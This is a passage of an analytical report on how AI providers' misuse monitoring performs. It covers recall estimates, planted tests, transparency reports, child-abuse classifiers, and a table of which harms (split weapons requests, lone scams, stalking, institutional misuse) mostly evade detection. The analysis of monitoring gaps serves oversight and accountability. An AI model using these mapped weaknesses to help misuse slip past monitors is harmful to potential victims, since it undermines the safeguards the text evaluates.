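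Prevalence figures also change for reasons unrelated to users' behavior. On Instagram, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because Meta had changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples. YouTube's rate rose slightly in early 2025 after the company tightened its rules on online gambling, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

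Views are a poor measure of the harm that monitoring misses in chats. A post does more harm if more people see it, but a conversation usually has one reader, and a single reply about a nerve agent could matter more than 10,000 insults. A provider would do better to estimate how much it misses separately for each kind of harm.

### Planted tests and outside audits

When a harm is too rare to find by sampling, testers can supply the examples. A provider could have contractors open ordinary accounts, work through scripted misuse, and record how many accounts the system flags, how many it bans, and how long this takes. If the system flagged 150 of 200 such accounts, its estimated recall would be 75%, with a margin of about six points. This would test the whole process, including the reviewers. OpenAI's published recall figures come from a narrower test of the classifier alone, using prepared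 examples.

Planted tests miss whatever the testers haven't thought of. A contractor can imitate last year's scam, but not one that nobody has discovered.

An outside audit can establish whether a company calculates its figures properly. Barnett, a statistician at MIT, concluded that YouTube's approach was statistically sound. Google paid for the review, and Barnett had no access to the underlying data and didn't evaluate how well human raters judged videos. According to Meta (2022), the accounting firm EY assessed the controls on how Meta collects, moves and combines its data. Such reviews are useful, but a correctly calculated figure is still wrong if the labels it is based on are wrong. Outsiders learned more about what moderation missed from BSR's review of Meta's Arabic and Hebrew moderation, because BSR's staff examined individual cases.

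An independent group that advised Facebook on its measurements wanted prevalence figures for particular regions, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). Facebook planned to adopt some of the group's suggestions and called a few others infeasible.

### What AI providers publish

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives counts of bans, appeals and child-safety reports, with links to threat reports and figures on government requests for data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* covers government requests and child-safety reports. Neither page includes an estimate of how much misuse goes undetected. The closest substitutes are the recall figures in OpenAI's system cards and its forecast of how often ChatGPT's replies would break the harassment policy.

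OpenAI's first Community Safety Report will cover July to December 2026. The company has promised anonymised examples of violence-related harm, an explanation of how it trains its systems to detect such harm, and "relevant data". It hasn't said which measures the report will contain, as Rijo points out, and it hasn't committed to publishing the number of bans or of chats that ChatGPT ends by itself. The most valuable addition would be an estimate of missed threats based on a random sample, but nothing in the announcement indicates that OpenAI plans one.

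State laws add little here. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these mainly as catastrophes, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar reporting requirement. Fraud, stalking and most shootings would fall outside these definitions, and neither law requires providers to estimate their monitors' recall.

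### Four properties of detectable misuse

Without direct measurements of what a monitor misses, the best guide is the kind of harm involved. Four properties make misuse easier to catch. A **recognisable signature** in the text or file lets software find it. A **clear line between harmful and lawful use** lets the provider act on a flag without knowing who the user is. **Repetition across accounts** helps investigators link them, and **a person outside the chat** may report what the provider can't see.

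The ratings in the table are judgements. Nobody has published recall on live traffic for any of these harms, so the last column is inferred from the ratings and the evidence below.

| Harm | Signature | Clear line | Repetition | Outside reporter | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known child-abuse images | Strong | Yes | Common | Hotlines, other companies | Mostly caught |
| New child-abuse images | Moderate | Usually | Less common | Rarely anyone | Partly caught |
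| Weapons requests | Moderate | Blurred by research | Rare | Rarely anyone | Reply often blocked, user may go unnoticed |
| Hacking | Moderate | No | Sometimes | Victims, security companies | Partly caught, often late |
| Scams | Weak | Only in context | Common in large groups | Victims, platforms | Large groups caught late, individuals mostly missed |
| Influence operations | Weak | Depends on who is posting | Common | Platforms, researchers | Often caught, after weeks or months |
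| Stalking or abuse of a partner | Weak | Only in context | Rare | The victim, who seldom knows of the chat | Mostly missed |
| An individual planning violence | Varies | Depends on intent | Rare | Family, friends, police | Caught mainly if the user states a plan |
| Harmful use by a lawful customer or government | Weak | Disputed | Within one customer | Employees, journalists | Mostly missed |

### Child-abuse images

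Known child-abuse images have all four properties. Possession is a crime in most countries, the same files circulate for years, and hash matching can identify a copy without anyone interpreting it. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for new material. Another 193 concerned other matters such as grooming, trafficking or immediate danger to a child. The published categories do not account for the remaining 254.

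OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the same period, covering 126,226 pieces of content. In the first half of 2025 it had made 75,027.

None of these numbers measures recall, because recall also depends on how much abuse material the company failed to find. Suppose one provider receives 10,000 illegal images and reports 9,000, while another receives 200,000 and reports 100,000. The second makes eleven times as many reports but misses half the images. OpenAI's total is more than eight times Anthropic's, but that could reflect having more users, the products it offers or better detection. The 69% rise in OpenAI's reports over a year is equally hard to interpret.

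The number of reports also doesn't show the number of offenders, which could be the same or far lower. In its notes to the 2025 figures, OpenAI explains that it may submit several reports about one user or one image, that it counts supplements to earlier reports, and that one report can contain many files. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, it reports users who request such material as well as those who upload it.

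Even the split between Anthropic's categories is a poor guide to what users upload. Suppose for simplicity that each report concerns one image, and that hash matching finds 95% of known images while the classifier finds 50% of new ones. Users would then have uploaded about 13,300 known images and 4,000 new ones. New images would make up 23% of these uploads, though they make up only 14% of the reports in those two categories. Anthropic would also have missed three times as many new images as known ones.

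New images are harder to detect because there is no fingerprint to match. Some classifiers learn from real abuse material, which few organisations can legally access. Others combine nudity detection with age estimation, and can fail when the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*.

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier it had trained with NCMEC's help. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 with the same 200 among them, and precision would rise from 20% to 38%. Recall would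 hardly change, because the new tool would find about as many abusive images as the old one. Reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were new abuse material.

OpenAI also published the classifier's results for different groups of children. The main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). It therefore missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often. These results are from a test set, and the gap on real uploads may be different. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the gap in its test results, since other developers publish no comparable figures and could be doing worse.

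Report counts may soon become even harder to compare over time. ChatGPT now shows a warning to people who try to find abuse material and directs them to help, and OpenAI pauses their access for 24 hours. If they keep trying, OpenAI may close their account or report them to the authorities. If some first attempts that used to be reported now lead only to a warning and a pause, the number of reports will fall even if nothing else changes.

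### Weapons and hacking

Requests for help with biological or chemical weapons are easier to detect than most harmful text because they use distinctive technical language, though honest researchers use the same language. OpenAI's high recall on hard biology examples and the long red-teaming of Anthropic's classifiers suggest that these systems stop most direct attempts. A request split into several parts is more likely to get through.

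A provider can block a reply without finding the person who asked for it. Most blocked exchanges are probably innocent, so the provider can't investigate every user involved as a suspect. Someone who gives up after one refusal will probably remain unidentified, since there is no victim yet to complain and a lone attacker may use only one account.

Hacking seems somewhat harder to catch, since defenders and attackers can need identical code. The same OpenAI monitor missed nearly four times as large a share of the cybersecurity examples as of the biology ones. However, hacking victims often hire investigators, who find servers, access keys and malware that a provider can compare with its own records. This helps catch groups that attack repeatedly, but it comes too late for the first victim, as when attackers used a stolen key to Claude for about three weeks.

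### Scams and influence operations

A message such as "I've moved to a new number, write to me here" contains nothing that a classifier could recognise as harmful. Scams have to look ordinary to work, and that message becomes harmful only when somebody sends it under a false identity. A monitor that reads single messages will therefore miss most scams.

Larger scam groups are easier to detect because of their size. Meta closed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025. It also removed over 159 million scam advertisements, 92% of them before anyone reported them, though that percentage excludes the advertisements it didn't find. AI providers have fewer accounts to compare and rarely hear from victims. They have caught scam centres partly through tips from platforms, such as the one WhatsApp gave OpenAI. A person who runs romance scams alone, from one account and in one language,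 can probably continue undetected for a long time.

Influence operations look similar from inside a chat, and again most of the evidence comes from the accounts around them. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of Russian ChatGPT accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation of AI-written social media posts led to a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

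Propagandists have to publish their work, which gives platforms, journalists and researchers a chance to notice it even when the AI provider doesn't. Influence operations are therefore more likely to be discovered eventually than most scams, whose messages usually reach only the victim. Discovery can still take months. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta stopped an Iranian network that had begun targeting English speakers that summer. Researchers may also miss operations that attract no audience, so the published cases could be a small share of the total.

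### Stalking and planned violence

Stalking and partner abuse have almost none of the properties that help a monitor. "How do I see where a phone is?" is a normal question from a parent or someone who left a phone on a train. It becomes harmful when a man asks it about the phone of a woman who has left him, and he needn't mention her. He uses one account, so there is no network of accounts to find. The woman is more likely to complain to the police or a phone company than to the AI provider.

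Monitoring catches some of these users, as in the Florida cyberstalking case that OpenAI cited. Users who describe their anger at length, as people often do with a chatbot, give a monitor much more evidence than those who only ask practical questions. I suspect that monitoring catches the first group fairly often and the second hardly ever, and that the second group is larger.

The same is true of individuals who plan violence. The Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported was accused of spending two months discussing his plans, and the woman in Florida whom Anthropic reported had named her target. In both cases the threatening words were in the chat. A monitor has much less evidence when someone asks only how a gun works or when a building opens.

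Providers can partly avoid guessing intent by restricting some answers for everyone. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would no longer reconstruct past mass attacks or explain how the attackers got their weapons, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. For teenagers, it will also withhold practical information about weapons and security systems, even if the question looks harmless, Constantin reports. These limits apply to attackers whom no classifier would flag, but also to historians and teenagers who hunt.

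### Lawful customers and governments

Usage monitoring is meant to catch people who break a provider's rules, so it is badly suited to detecting a customer who causes harm while appearing to follow them. An insurer might use an assistant to write thousands of polite letters that wrongly refuse claims, or a police force might have it summarise what dissidents post online. Each request would look like office work, and in some countries all of it would be legal.

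The usual remedies are also weaker when the customer is an organisation. A provider can report a stalker to the police, but this doesn't work if the police are the ones misusing the assistant. Large organisations are more likely to have zero data retention, or a contract under which their own staff receive the flags. Repetition is also a weak sign of misuse, because normal businesses may send the same kind of request a million times.

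Anthropic's investigators found a consultant who was building a surveillance system for the state in Mali, and a studio whose dating apps deceived their customers, though finding the studio depended on evidence from outside the chats. The claim that providers miss most such use is an inference, and it is hard to test because people disagree about which government surveillance counts as misuse. Employees, journalists and the people affected are probably better placed to expose such use than an automated monitor.

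### Crimes discovered afterwards

Investigators sometimes find chats on a suspect's phone or computer after a crime. Of the four methods, only this one starts from real harm, and each case raises the question of whether the provider could have known.

On 1 January 2025 an American soldier killed himself in a Tesla Cybertruck that exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel. A week later the police announced that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. The company had the text, so a monitor could have seen his questions. But hunters and fireworks enthusiasts ask similar ones, and only a system that considered his questions together could have raised much suspicion. Unless he also mentioned the hotel or a wish to hurt someone, a reviewer would have had little to tell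 the police.

In May 2025 a man died while bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. An FBI affidavit in the case against his alleged supplier says the bomber had used an AI chat application to research powerful explosions with ammonium nitrate and fuel. This is a recognisable request, and a monitor with access to the text should have had a good chance of flagging it. The affidavit doesn't name the application, so outsiders can't tell whether its provider kept the conversation, flagged it or refused to answer.

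In the third case, US prosecutors announced charges in December 2025 against a Pittsburgh podcaster accused of stalking and threatening at least 11 women. According to the indictment, he called ChatGPT his therapist and best friend, and claimed that it had encouraged him. People outside the chat knew about the danger long before the charges, and some of the women had court orders against him, but none of these people had a reason to contact OpenAI. Depending on what he typed, the company might have seen how he talked about women, but it couldn't have known about the court orders unless he mentioned them.

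The attacks at Florida State University and at the Finnish school were also linked to ChatGPT only afterwards. Such cases show that monitoring misses some serious crimes, or detects them without anyone acting, but not how often. The police search the devices of suspects they have caught, mostly after violent crimes. A phishing email written by an assistant looks like any other, so nobody may ever trace it to the provider. Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were, because nobody publishes the similar questions from people who never hurt anyone.

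Providers could learn more from these cases than outsiders can. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts and 28 emergency requests. For each request that concerned a suspect in a serious crime, it could check whether its system had flagged the account before the request arrived. It would have to exclude suspects who had used ChatGPT only for unrelated purposes. If 60 suspects had discussed the crime and the monitor had flagged 20 of them, the company could estimate recall at 33%, based on real suspects who had strong reasons to hide their intentions. The sample would be small and unrepresentative, but OpenAI could collect it without reading the conversations of anyone the police hadn't already asked about.
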